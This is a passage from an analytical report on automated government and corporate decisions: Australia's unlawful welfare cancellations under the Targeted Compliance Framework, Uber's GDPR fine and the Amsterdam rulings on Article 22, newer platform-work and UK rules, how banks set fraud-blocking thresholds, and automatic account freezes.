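The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading. Morrison welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).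 The result is uncomfortable because a minister can escape blame when officials misinformed him, while most of those officials can point to colleagues, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

### A law that changed and software that did not

Australians on unemployment benefits must usually look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these duties through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which relies on a large, mostly automated computer system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how someone could lose their income under it. Private companies that the government pays to help people find work record a demerit when a client misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, the benefits agency, Services Australia, interviews the person. If the agency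 decides they can meet their obligations, they enter the "penalty zone". There, a first failure costs a week's benefit and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, the system cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

An officer at Services Australia examined each of these third failures and decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer was not satisfied and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately.

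Automatic cancellation matched the law until April 2022. The law had said that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment when there was no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officers also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. Someone might have missed a morning appointment without a good excuse, for example, but turned up the same afternoon. The software still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded the failure, without officers considering whether cancellation was appropriate. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

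In the terms introduced earlier, the finding on the excuse involved prior review, but the choice of penalty was solely automated. A diagram of the process would have shown a human in the loop, even though the officer's finding no longer settled the case.

### How two departments missed it

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had asked for the new wording, but it thought it was bringing the law into line with existing practice and planned no changes to its processes. Its policy staff knew how much of the process was automatic and its lawyers knew what the new wording meant, but each group assumed that the other shared its knowledge, so neither saw the problem. The lawyers later said the amendment was "never designed to support automation".

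Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of the word "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". The two agencies met four days later, and DEWR repeated that nothing would change in practice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could find no record of how Services Australia had satisfied itself that this was true. The bill went to Parliament a month after the meeting.

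Routine quality checks could not have caught the error. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but the rules were out of date. Services Australia checked individual decisions on the assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on another matter.

Cancellations continued for almost ten months after that. DEWR took nearly six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but it did not stop the cancellations until July. It made no public announcement at the time and told the Ombudsman only in November. The Ombudsman considered that the department had passed the risk to job seekers "rather than assuming the risk for itself". Pausing the cancellations would have cost the government a few weeks of benefit for each person, some of which it might not have owed, whereas continuing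 them left people already below the poverty line without an income for a month.

The same 2022 law required DEWR to draw up a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people who use its online services. The department was still drafting the framework when the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, and then delayed it to match the government's wider response to Robodebt.

### Comparing the two failures

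Robodebt's rule was unlawful from the first day, and better software could not have made it lawful. The government needed to get sound legal advice before the launch and follow it. The cancellation software did what the law required for almost four years, then became unlawful when Parliament changed the statute and nobody updated the code. A legal review in 2018 would have approved it. To prevent that failure, someone had to track which code depended on which parts of the statute and recheck it whenever Parliament amended them.

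The officials also behaved differently in the two cases. Two of those behind Robodebt deliberately misled others, whereas the Ombudsman's account of the cancellations mainly describes officials relying on untested assumptions. But both departments were slow to act on unwelcome draft advice, and the delay harmed people on benefits.

The cancellations also offer some evidence of how much human discretion would have mattered. DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 by 1 December 2025. By the department's own assessment, proper use of discretion would probably have prevented about two thirds of the cancellations. The true share could be lower, because officials reviewing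 a known mistake may be more generous than an officer deciding a penalty at the time.

Decision-makers also need information to exercise discretion. The Ombudsman found that the employment companies gave Services Australia thin, generic records about job seekers. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of the agency's findings that someone was not capable of meeting their obligations rested on facts the person had newly disclosed. An interview could bring out missing information, but in the cases the Ombudsman examined, much depended on how well people could speak up for themselves to a stranger.

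First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those who unlawfully lost their payments, compared with 16 per cent of those using the employment services. The software cancelled every payment that reached the last step, so the disparity must have arisen earlier, when companies gave out demerits and officers judged excuses. A proper decision about the penalty would have been a last chance to correct the disparity, so the lack of one may have affected who was harmed.

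### Repair and resumption

By December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, about A$1,445 each, which was roughly the four weeks of benefit they had lost. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged the process neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted compensation for anything more, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim and find evidence from up to three years earlier, even though the government had made the error. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when their benefit had been cancelled.

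The 964 are a small part of the problem. The system also cancels the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension, and a fault cut two days off that deadline by counting from the wrong date. Under DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, people who lost payments in this way since December 2020 can apply for compensation, as can some whose payments stopped because they had refused or left a job. The department began inviting claims in October 2026 and will usually accept a written statement as proof of the lost benefit, which partly addresses the Ombudsman's criticism. It does not compensate for stress or humiliation alone.

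In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that human decision-makers would consider a person's circumstances, such as the risk of homelessness or domestic violence, before reducing or cancelling their payments for missed obligations. Cancellations for persistent failures, the kind that affected the 964, will stay paused until that safeguard is in place. Simon Duggan, who heads the department, expects this in early 2027, according to his *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026).

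Cancellations for missing the four-week deadline resumed on 26 October 2026, after changes to the software and to the guidance for decision-makers. Before the pause, the government stopped more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). The centre and other welfare groups objected that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions, and that callers trying to contest a penalty routinely waited more than three hours. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft when the cancellations resumed, as DEWR (2026) acknowledges, more than four years after Parliament required it.

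## Uber's automatic driver suspensions and the law on automated decisions

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers in Europe over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for these suspensions. The lawsuits in Michigan and Australia relied on due process and welfare law, but the Dutch authority applied a rule written for automated decisions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under that rule, a decision can be unlawful because of how an organisation made it, even if the driver was cheating.

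### How the software suspended drivers

Uber's systems tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, and deactivated an account when either raised suspicion, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The fraud suspensions included drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours that raised the fare or to accept trips they didn't intend to complete, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). Both patterns are fraud only if the driver meant to cheat. A driver may take a detour because a road is closed, or abandon a trip because the car has broken down. Michigan's MiDAS system had the same difficulty determining intent.

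| Trigger | What the software did | What the two sides say about staff |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Suspended the account temporarily | Uber says it never made such a suspension permanent without human review |
| Low customer ratings | Suspended the account temporarily | The authority found no human involvement |
| Persistently low ratings | Removed the driver permanently, according to the authority | Uber says it never automated permanent removal |

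A suspended driver could earn nothing through Uber until the company restored the account. Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, but drivers still lost income while they waited, even when staff later found nothing wrong.

### The complaint, the fine and Uber's defence

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States.

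The third decision from that complaint, dated 17 August 2026, found two violations. Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits, and it had not told drivers enough about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

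Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes all fraud suspensions. The authority has not published its own total, so outsiders cannot tell how many people lost income or for how long.

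The size of the fine depends more on Uber's revenue than on drivers' losses. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and this one is roughly 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. Uber may never pay all of it. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge. The fine does not compensate drivers. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

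The Michigan scandal became notorious for its error rate, but no comparable figure exists for Uber. The Dutch authority did not need one, because the violation was suspending drivers without human involvement. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Uber's software was inaccurate, but if it survives the appeal, it is better evidence of what regulators will demand from an organisation that lets software suspend people.

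### Dismissal by software in the Amsterdam courts

Other drivers had already gone to court over the next step, permanent account closure for fraud. Uber argued that people made those decisions. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's software applied dozens of rules to produce a fraud signal, which two members of the operational risk team then investigated. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output, and both had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the district court accepted this description and found meaningful human intervention.

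On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. On the facts before it, the court found that the Kraków team's review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in WageIndicator, *Uber / Drivers*, 2023), so the decisions were solely automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court thought it plausible that a person had really intervened in that case.

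The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had affected these particular drivers. A second employee's approval adds little protection if both employees see only what the software collected. A conversation with the driver can bring in new facts, but the employee may not act on them, so it was fairly generous to accept the fourth decision because of the interview.

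The appeal court had ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, but in October 2023 the district court found that it still had not done so for two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. Uber had supplied more information about the human review that the appeal court had dismissed as symbolic. The penalties had reached €584,000 by then and were growing by €4,000 a day, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

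### What Article 22 covers

Lawyers sometimes call Article 22 the Kafka provision. Following the legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) divides it into four conditions that must all hold: there is a decision, the organisation bases it solely on data processing, the processing is automated, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

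The Dutch authority treated even a temporary suspension as a decision in its own right. A later human review of whether to make the suspension permanent did not make up for the lack of human review at the start. This matters for any organisation that describes an automatic block as only a precaution while it investigates.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Under European regulators' guidance, as summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a decision can still be solely automated if human involvement is merely symbolic, so HMRC's manual suspensions of Child Benefit might well have counted. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it almost impossible to prove externally that a human actually made a decision, and argues that meeting the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight does not take a decision outside Article 22.

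*By automated means.* Fixed rules count here too, so Michigan's "logic trees" would have met this condition had they run in the EU.

The law on automated decisions applies to a decision only if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision about a pension or another benefit granted by law has legal effects. Uber's closure of a driver's account also had legal effects, because it ended the driver's contract. The Amsterdam court also found that losing access to the app affected the drivers considerably, which would have been enough even without a legal effect.

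A new lawsuit concerns how far this last condition extends. The Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International argues that Uber's software also makes prohibited decisions when it sets a driver's pay and allocates trips. According to its court filing, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (2026), the claim covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. Economists hired by the foundation provisionally estimate that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. A single trip offer has little effect, but thousands of them together determine a driver's income. If the court accepts that reasoning, Article 22 will apply to much more than suspensions and dismissals.

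### Exceptions and safeguards

Software may still make such a decision alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

None of the three exceptions suits a platform that suspends its drivers. Consent must be freely given, and drivers who would lose their jobs by refusing have little free choice. Regulators also read "necessary" strictly, so an organisation that could reasonably use a less intrusive method, such as having an employee review the case first, cannot easily rely on the contract exception. A welfare agency is more likely to qualify for an exception, because a parliament can authorise its system.

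An organisation that relies on Article 22's exceptions for contracts or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Many other laws also provide for human intervention. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies on solely automated decisions and found that 12 included a right to human intervention after the fact. Article 22's exceptions weaken its ban, and *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) describes the article as a set of conditions under which full automation is allowed.

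For a long time, how people described Article 22 hardly mattered. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls the provision's predecessor a "dead letter" and says Article 22 could plausibly see little use too. It has since seen more use. Besides the Uber fine, PPC Land lists an Austrian decision against automated credit scoring indicators in September 2025 and a Berlin ruling in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

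### Scores that other companies rely on

Many organisations buy their risk scores from another company. Without further rules, the supplier could deny responsibility for a decision by saying it only calculated a number, and the buyer could do the same by saying its employee only took that number into account. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed much of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

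SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, who then wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because any harm came from the lenders' independent choices. The court rejected this argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

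The conclusion was easier to reach because the German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every application, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. A lender that departs from one score in fifty presumably draws strongly on the score, and one that treats it as a minor factor among ten presumably does not, but the ruling sets no threshold in the wide range between them.

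Suppose the bank that stopped the £900 deposit operated in the EU and had bought its score from a fraud-detection company. If the bank almost always stopped payments that scored above 80, Article 22 could apply to the supplier as well as to the bank. This makes sense, because the supplier is the one that knows how the score was calculated. But the supplier cannot see the landlord or the closed telephone line, so the bank is still better placed to prevent the harm.

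According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so drivers are protected even if they don't know about it. The article gives people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which could have meant that the protection applied only once someone objected.

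### What an explanation must contain

People can contest a decision only if they know what it was based on. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but companies have disputed what that phrase means. The main authority is now *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

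datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes a passage requiring the company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a general brochure about scoring nor a page of formulas that the customer cannot follow would meet this requirement. The court suggested that a company might show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If Uber suspended a driver on suspicion of padding fares, it might list the trips that looked too long, give the routes the software had predicted and state how many fewer such trips would have avoided the suspension. The driver could then explain, for example, that a bridge closure had forced detours that week.

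Companies reasonably object that explaining these decisions also helps fraudsters avoid detection. For example, a driver who learns that the limit is five detours a week can safely take four. Uber made this argument in Amsterdam and also claimed trade secrecy, but the appeal court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. It ordered Uber to disclose the factors and their relative weight at an aggregate level. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that, under a later CJEU ruling, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. This protects legitimate secrets, but a dispute before a regulator does little for a driver who wants to get back to work this week.

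The Amsterdam court held that the right covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person has the final say. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a genuine human reviewer no longer has to explain the software, even if the reviewer relied heavily on it.

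### Rules for Britain, for platforms and for California

Britain inherited Article 22, but new rules replaced it in February 2026. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes them, these rules permit solely automated decisions by default unless the decisions use sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define that phrase.

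The EU has moved in the opposite direction for platform workers. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, whether the worker is an employee or self-employed. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and reply to any request for a review within two weeks.

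| | Article 22 of the GDPR | UK rules since February 2026 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software suspend a worker alone? | Not unless an exception applies | Yes, in most cases | No |
| Main exceptions | Contract, legal authorisation, explicit consent | Stricter limits where sensitive data are used | None for suspensions |
| Right to a person afterwards | Yes, where the contract or consent exception applies | Yes | Yes, with a reply within two weeks |

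Most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in London. If software suspends a driver there today, the driver would normally have to request human review after losing access to the app, while a driver in Lisbon should have had that review beforehand. On its face, the directive rules out even a one-hour automatic suspension. It does not define how carefully the human reviewer must consider each case, so the argument about whether human review is merely symbolic will continue.

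California enacted a law on automated discipline and dismissal at its second attempt. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. In his veto message, he shared the concern about harm to workers but objected that the bill required notices about even innocuous tools and restricted employers too broadly. He also noted that new state privacy regulations partly overlapped with the bill. Newsom signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it becomes operative in July 2027. His objections to the first bill were mostly about its breadth, and they have much less force against a rule limited to decisions in which someone may lose a job.

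### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. This rewording may change little by itself, because the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

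A change to the contract exception would matter more. Under the proposal, a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank or insurer would no longer have to explain why an employee could not have looked at the case. It would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, and customers would keep their right to human intervention afterwards. In practice, though, EU law on such contracts would come close to the British model.

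PPC Land argues that the Uber case would have been different under this text. Uber could have made a stronger argument that suspending suspected fraudsters was necessary to run its service. It would have had more trouble with the finding that it failed to inform drivers, because that finding does not depend on the contract exception. The Platform Work Directive would still require a human decision for future suspensions, so the change would mainly benefit organisations outside platform work. National governments set out their position on the package in the Council of the EU in October 2026, but the article changes only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

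### A ban or permission with safeguards

The oldest argument for a ban concerns dignity. Article 22 was originally meant to protect people from "being treated as a mere object", as *Normative Challenges* puts it, and a driver whom software dismisses without a hearing can make this complaint even if the ratings were accurate. Taken alone, the argument would prohibit too much, because few people feel degraded when software refuses them a parking permit. *Normative Challenges* therefore proposes defining in advance where the ban should apply, for example where nobody can explain the criteria to the person affected, or where the decision concerns something essential to a decent life. A driver's main source of income seems essential in this sense.

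A more practical argument is that safeguards after the decision come late and help only those who use them. Suspended drivers lose their earnings while they wait for an answer. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention. Requiring human review before the decision puts the effort on the organisation and protects people who are too busy, frightened or badly informed to complain.

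Supporters of permitting automated decisions can reply that a ban encourages companies to fake human review. If a person's presence makes a decision lawful, companies will employ people to be present, and the Kraków team suggests how little that can achieve. *The European Union general data protection regulation* notes that much real automated decision-making supplements human judgement and so appears to escape the prohibition. This is a good criticism of how Article 22 works, but the British rules have the same problem. Their safeguards also apply only where meaningful human involvement is missing, so a company can still use a nominal reviewer to escape them, though it is probably less tempted to because complying is less burdensome.

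Another, simpler argument for permitting automated decisions is that many are useful and easy to correct. The same paper gives the example of an insurer, John, whose software sets the terms of a contract with a customer, Jane. It suggests that a telephone line on which Jane can ask a human to reconsider would satisfy her interests. That seems right for an insurance quote, because Jane can ring before she signs and loses little if the answer takes a day. But a suspended driver who waits a day for an answer loses that day's income.

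How well permission works therefore depends on what happens between the decision and the review, and on whether the organisation needed to act before the review. Uber's two kinds of suspension differ in urgency. A driver who is inflating fares may cheat several more passengers before an employee opens the file, so there is an argument for a short automatic suspension, with a review within hours and pay for drivers who turn out to be innocent. Customer ratings build up over weeks or months, so an employee has time to read them and ask the driver about them before Uber closes the account.

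## Banks that block payments and freeze accounts automatically

A bank may have only seconds to stop a stolen payment before the money is out of reach, whereas Uber's software suspended drivers over ratings that had built up for weeks. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that thieves took £1.28 billion through payment fraud in Britain in 2025. Banks stopped another £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. That was 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take this way. Automatic blocks help prevent this fraud, but they have also locked innocent people out of their accounts for weeks, and some of those people faced eviction.

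### How banks score payments and accounts

A fraud model assesses one payment at a time, while the customer waits. Besides the amount and the payee, it may use the customer's behaviour in the app. Software from BioCatch, which contributed to UK Finance's report, detects small departures from a customer's usual behaviour, which can reveal a thief who has the right password.

A high score may lead a bank to restrict a customer's account as well as stop the payment. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, has dealt with cases of both. Monzo automatically blocks certain payments until it is satisfied they are genuine (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN 6029466*). Santander stopped a customer's £229 loan to a friend and also blocked his online banking (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-6025207*). Lloyds suspended a customer's account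 access over a payment of about £500 to a tradesperson, and restored it when he called the next day (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-6031899*).

To detect money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money, banks usually examine an account over a longer period. The grounds for suspicion listed in the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation include the size and pattern of transactions, the links between them, and whether they fit what the bank knows about the customer. A student's account might attract attention if it received twenty small transfers from strangers and sent the total abroad the next day.

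People play a larger part in these cases. In Britain, suspicions go to a nominated officer inside the bank, who decides whether to report them to the National Crime Agency. British banks and building societies recorded 1,684,712 internal reports in 2024/25 and passed on 620,872, or 37 per cent, according to *FOI2025/01717*, the Financial Conduct Authority's response to a freedom of information request. If the bank has already restricted a customer's account, an officer's later decision not to report does little to help the customer.

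### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a bank's software checks 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It stops 800 of the fraudulent payments and 4,995 genuine ones. Its precision, the share of stopped payments that are fraudulent, is 800 out of 5,795, or about 14 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm comes from stopping a genuine payment and from missing a fraudulent one.

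Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *C* the cost of stopping a genuine payment and *L* the loss from letting a fraudulent one through.

1. If the bank lets the payment through, the expected loss is *p* × *L*.
2. If the bank stops it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because stopping is a mistake only when the payment is genuine.
3. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

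The threshold that minimises total cost is therefore *p*\* = *C*/(*C* + *L*). The formula assumes that stopping a fraud saves the whole loss and that the bank knows the true probability of fraud. A score of 87 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 87 per cent chance of fraud, so the bank must first find out how often payments with each score are fraudulent.

This example assumes a fraud loss of £500. The British average in 2025 was about £315 a case, based on UK Finance's totals. The other amounts are invented.

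| What the bank counts | *C* | *L* | Threshold *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own £5 cost per wrong block, and the whole fraud loss | £5 | £500 | 1.0% |
| The same, plus £95 of harm to the customer | £100 | £500 | 16.7% |
| Its own £5 cost, and only the £100 of the loss that it must bear | £5 | £100 | 4.8% |

If a bank blocks any payment with at least a 1 per cent chance of fraud, it will stop some payments even when 99 out of 100 like them are genuine. This threshold makes sense for a bank that loses £5 on each wrong block and £500 on each fraud. If the bank also counts the £95 that each wrong block costs the customer, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent, although the model and the data are the same. Setting the threshold therefore involves a moral choice about whose losses count, which a more accurate model would not settle.

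Counting the harm to customers also changes the assessment of the whole system. The 800 stopped frauds save £400,000. The 4,995 mistakes cost the bank about £25,000, but they cost the bank and its customers together almost £500,000. When customers' losses are included, the software does more harm than good at its present setting. Raising the threshold would be a better remedy than switching the software off, because of the blocked payments, those just above the threshold are the least likely to be fraudulent.

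The third row of the table shows why refund rules matter. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer persuades the customer to make the payment. Victims got back 88 per cent of the losses covered by the scheme in its first year. A bank that used to bear £100 of a £500 loss and now bears all of it has a reason to cut its threshold from about 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The scheme protects victims but encourages banks to stop more genuine payments. Before it began, *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?*, by the British consumer group Which?, reported concerns that the scheme would also lead to more account closures.

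An average loss of £95 per customer could mean that every customer loses £95, or that five in 100 lose £1,900 each and the rest lose nothing. The formula gives the same result in both cases. Whether it is fair to impose large losses on a few people to protect others is a question for ethical theory.

### Frozen benefit cards in the United States

The best-documented case of automatic freezing concerns Bank of America, which issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 American states. The law required the bank to investigate when cardholders reported that someone had taken their money. Until September 2020, its staff might compare the location of the withdrawal with the cardholder's home, look at cash machine footage or contact the cardholder. Claims surged during the pandemic, and on 28 September the bank replaced these steps with an automatic filter, according to the *Consent Order*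 (2022) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator.

The bank automatically rejected any claim that met at least one of the filter's three indicators and, for most of the next six months, also froze the cardholder's account. It decided the claims of more than 100,000 people using the filter alone, until it stopped relying on the filter in June 2021. In California, the bank wrongly rejected tens of thousands this way. It also ran the filter on claims it had already paid there, and took back the money for more than 11,000 of them.

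People with frozen accounts went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. The bank did not mention the freeze in its rejection letters to Californians. To regain access, they generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment department, which in August 2020 answered and resolved 1 per cent of its calls. The bank had not told the department about the filter. The bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or legal aid group, or the media.

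The bank knew the filter was a substitute for proper investigation. It acknowledged in an internal presentation that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". From 18 March 2021, the bank blocked the cards instead of freezing the accounts, and let people unblock them by proving their identity to the bank itself. It could presumably have done this from the start without reviewing every account in detail. The bank agreed to the regulator's order without admitting or denying the findings.

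American law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or to competition outweigh the injury. A bank that counts only its own £5 cost in the formula leaves out the injury to consumers, which this test requires the regulator to weigh.

Other banks besides Bank of America have done this. In 2022, the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than 1 million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged a deposit as possibly fraudulent. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. In December 2023, a Minneapolis-based bank agreed to an order over claims that it had frozen the benefit cards of tens of thousands of people after widening its criteria, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*.

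### Account closures and complaints in Britain

The FCA's response gives totals for how often British banks and building societies turn customers away over financial crime. The figures don't show how often software made those decisions or how often those decisions were wrong.

| | 2019/20 | 2024/25 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers refused for financial crime reasons | 385,602 | 1,076,895 | 179% |
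| Existing customers dropped for these reasons | 256,176 | 473,556 | 85% |
| Internal reports of suspicion | 924,014 | 1,684,712 | 82% |
| Reports passed to the National Crime Agency | 469,190 | 620,872 | 32% |
| Staff in financial crime roles (full-time equivalent) | 11,256 | 20,009 | 78% |

The rise is steeper over a longer period. Retail and wholesale banks alone dropped 45,091 customers for these reasons in 2016/17 and 453,230 in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). A researcher at the Prosperity Institute, a think tank, objected that "nobody believes another 453,000 people are financial criminals". The FCA counts a case if financial crime was the main reason for ending the relationship, and that reason can be a suspicion that nobody tested.

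UK Finance replied that banks close accounts "only after extensive review and investigation" (O'Donnell, 2026, *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*). This is at least possible given the staffing figures, since refusals, closures and internal reports together come to about 160 a year for each member of financial crime staff, or three to four a week. These employees also have other work, including alerts that come to nothing, but at that rate banks have little excuse for closing an account without anyone having looked at it.

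The share of internal reports that nominated officers passed to the National Crime Agency fell from 51 to 37 per cent over the five years. They may have become stricter, or banks may be raising more unfounded suspicions. In the second case, restricting an account as soon as a suspicion arises would affect more innocent customers than it used to.

Complaints reveal only some of the mistakes. Which? reports that the ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about closures and restrictions in 2023–24, up 44 per cent in a year, and upheld 36 per cent of those it resolved, up from 26 per cent the year before. That is about 1,100 upheld complaints. The 36 per cent rate cannot be applied to all closures, because people who complain are more likely to have a good case, while many others with a good case never complain. Vulnerable customers may also find these controls harder to cope with. A&O Shearman's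 *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* mentions concerns, raised with the FCA, that they fare worse in getting and keeping accounts.

The ombudsman can correct a bad block but does not set thresholds. In one decision, the ombudsman found that an automated system at Halifax had acted "over-zealously and unreasonably" (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN 5785219*). In another, where Kroo's system had flagged a genuine payment and an employee had released it, the ombudsman declined to tell the bank how to configure its software, treating that as a commercial judgment (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN 6048841*). This limit is sensible for someone who hears one complaint at a time, but it leaves the choice between 1 and 17 per cent to the bank.

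### When the bank may not explain

A bank can usually explain an ordinary fraud block. When the Lloyds customer rang, an adviser told him that official records listed the company he was paying as dissolved, and recommended paying by debit card instead. He could then decide whether he still trusted the tradesperson.

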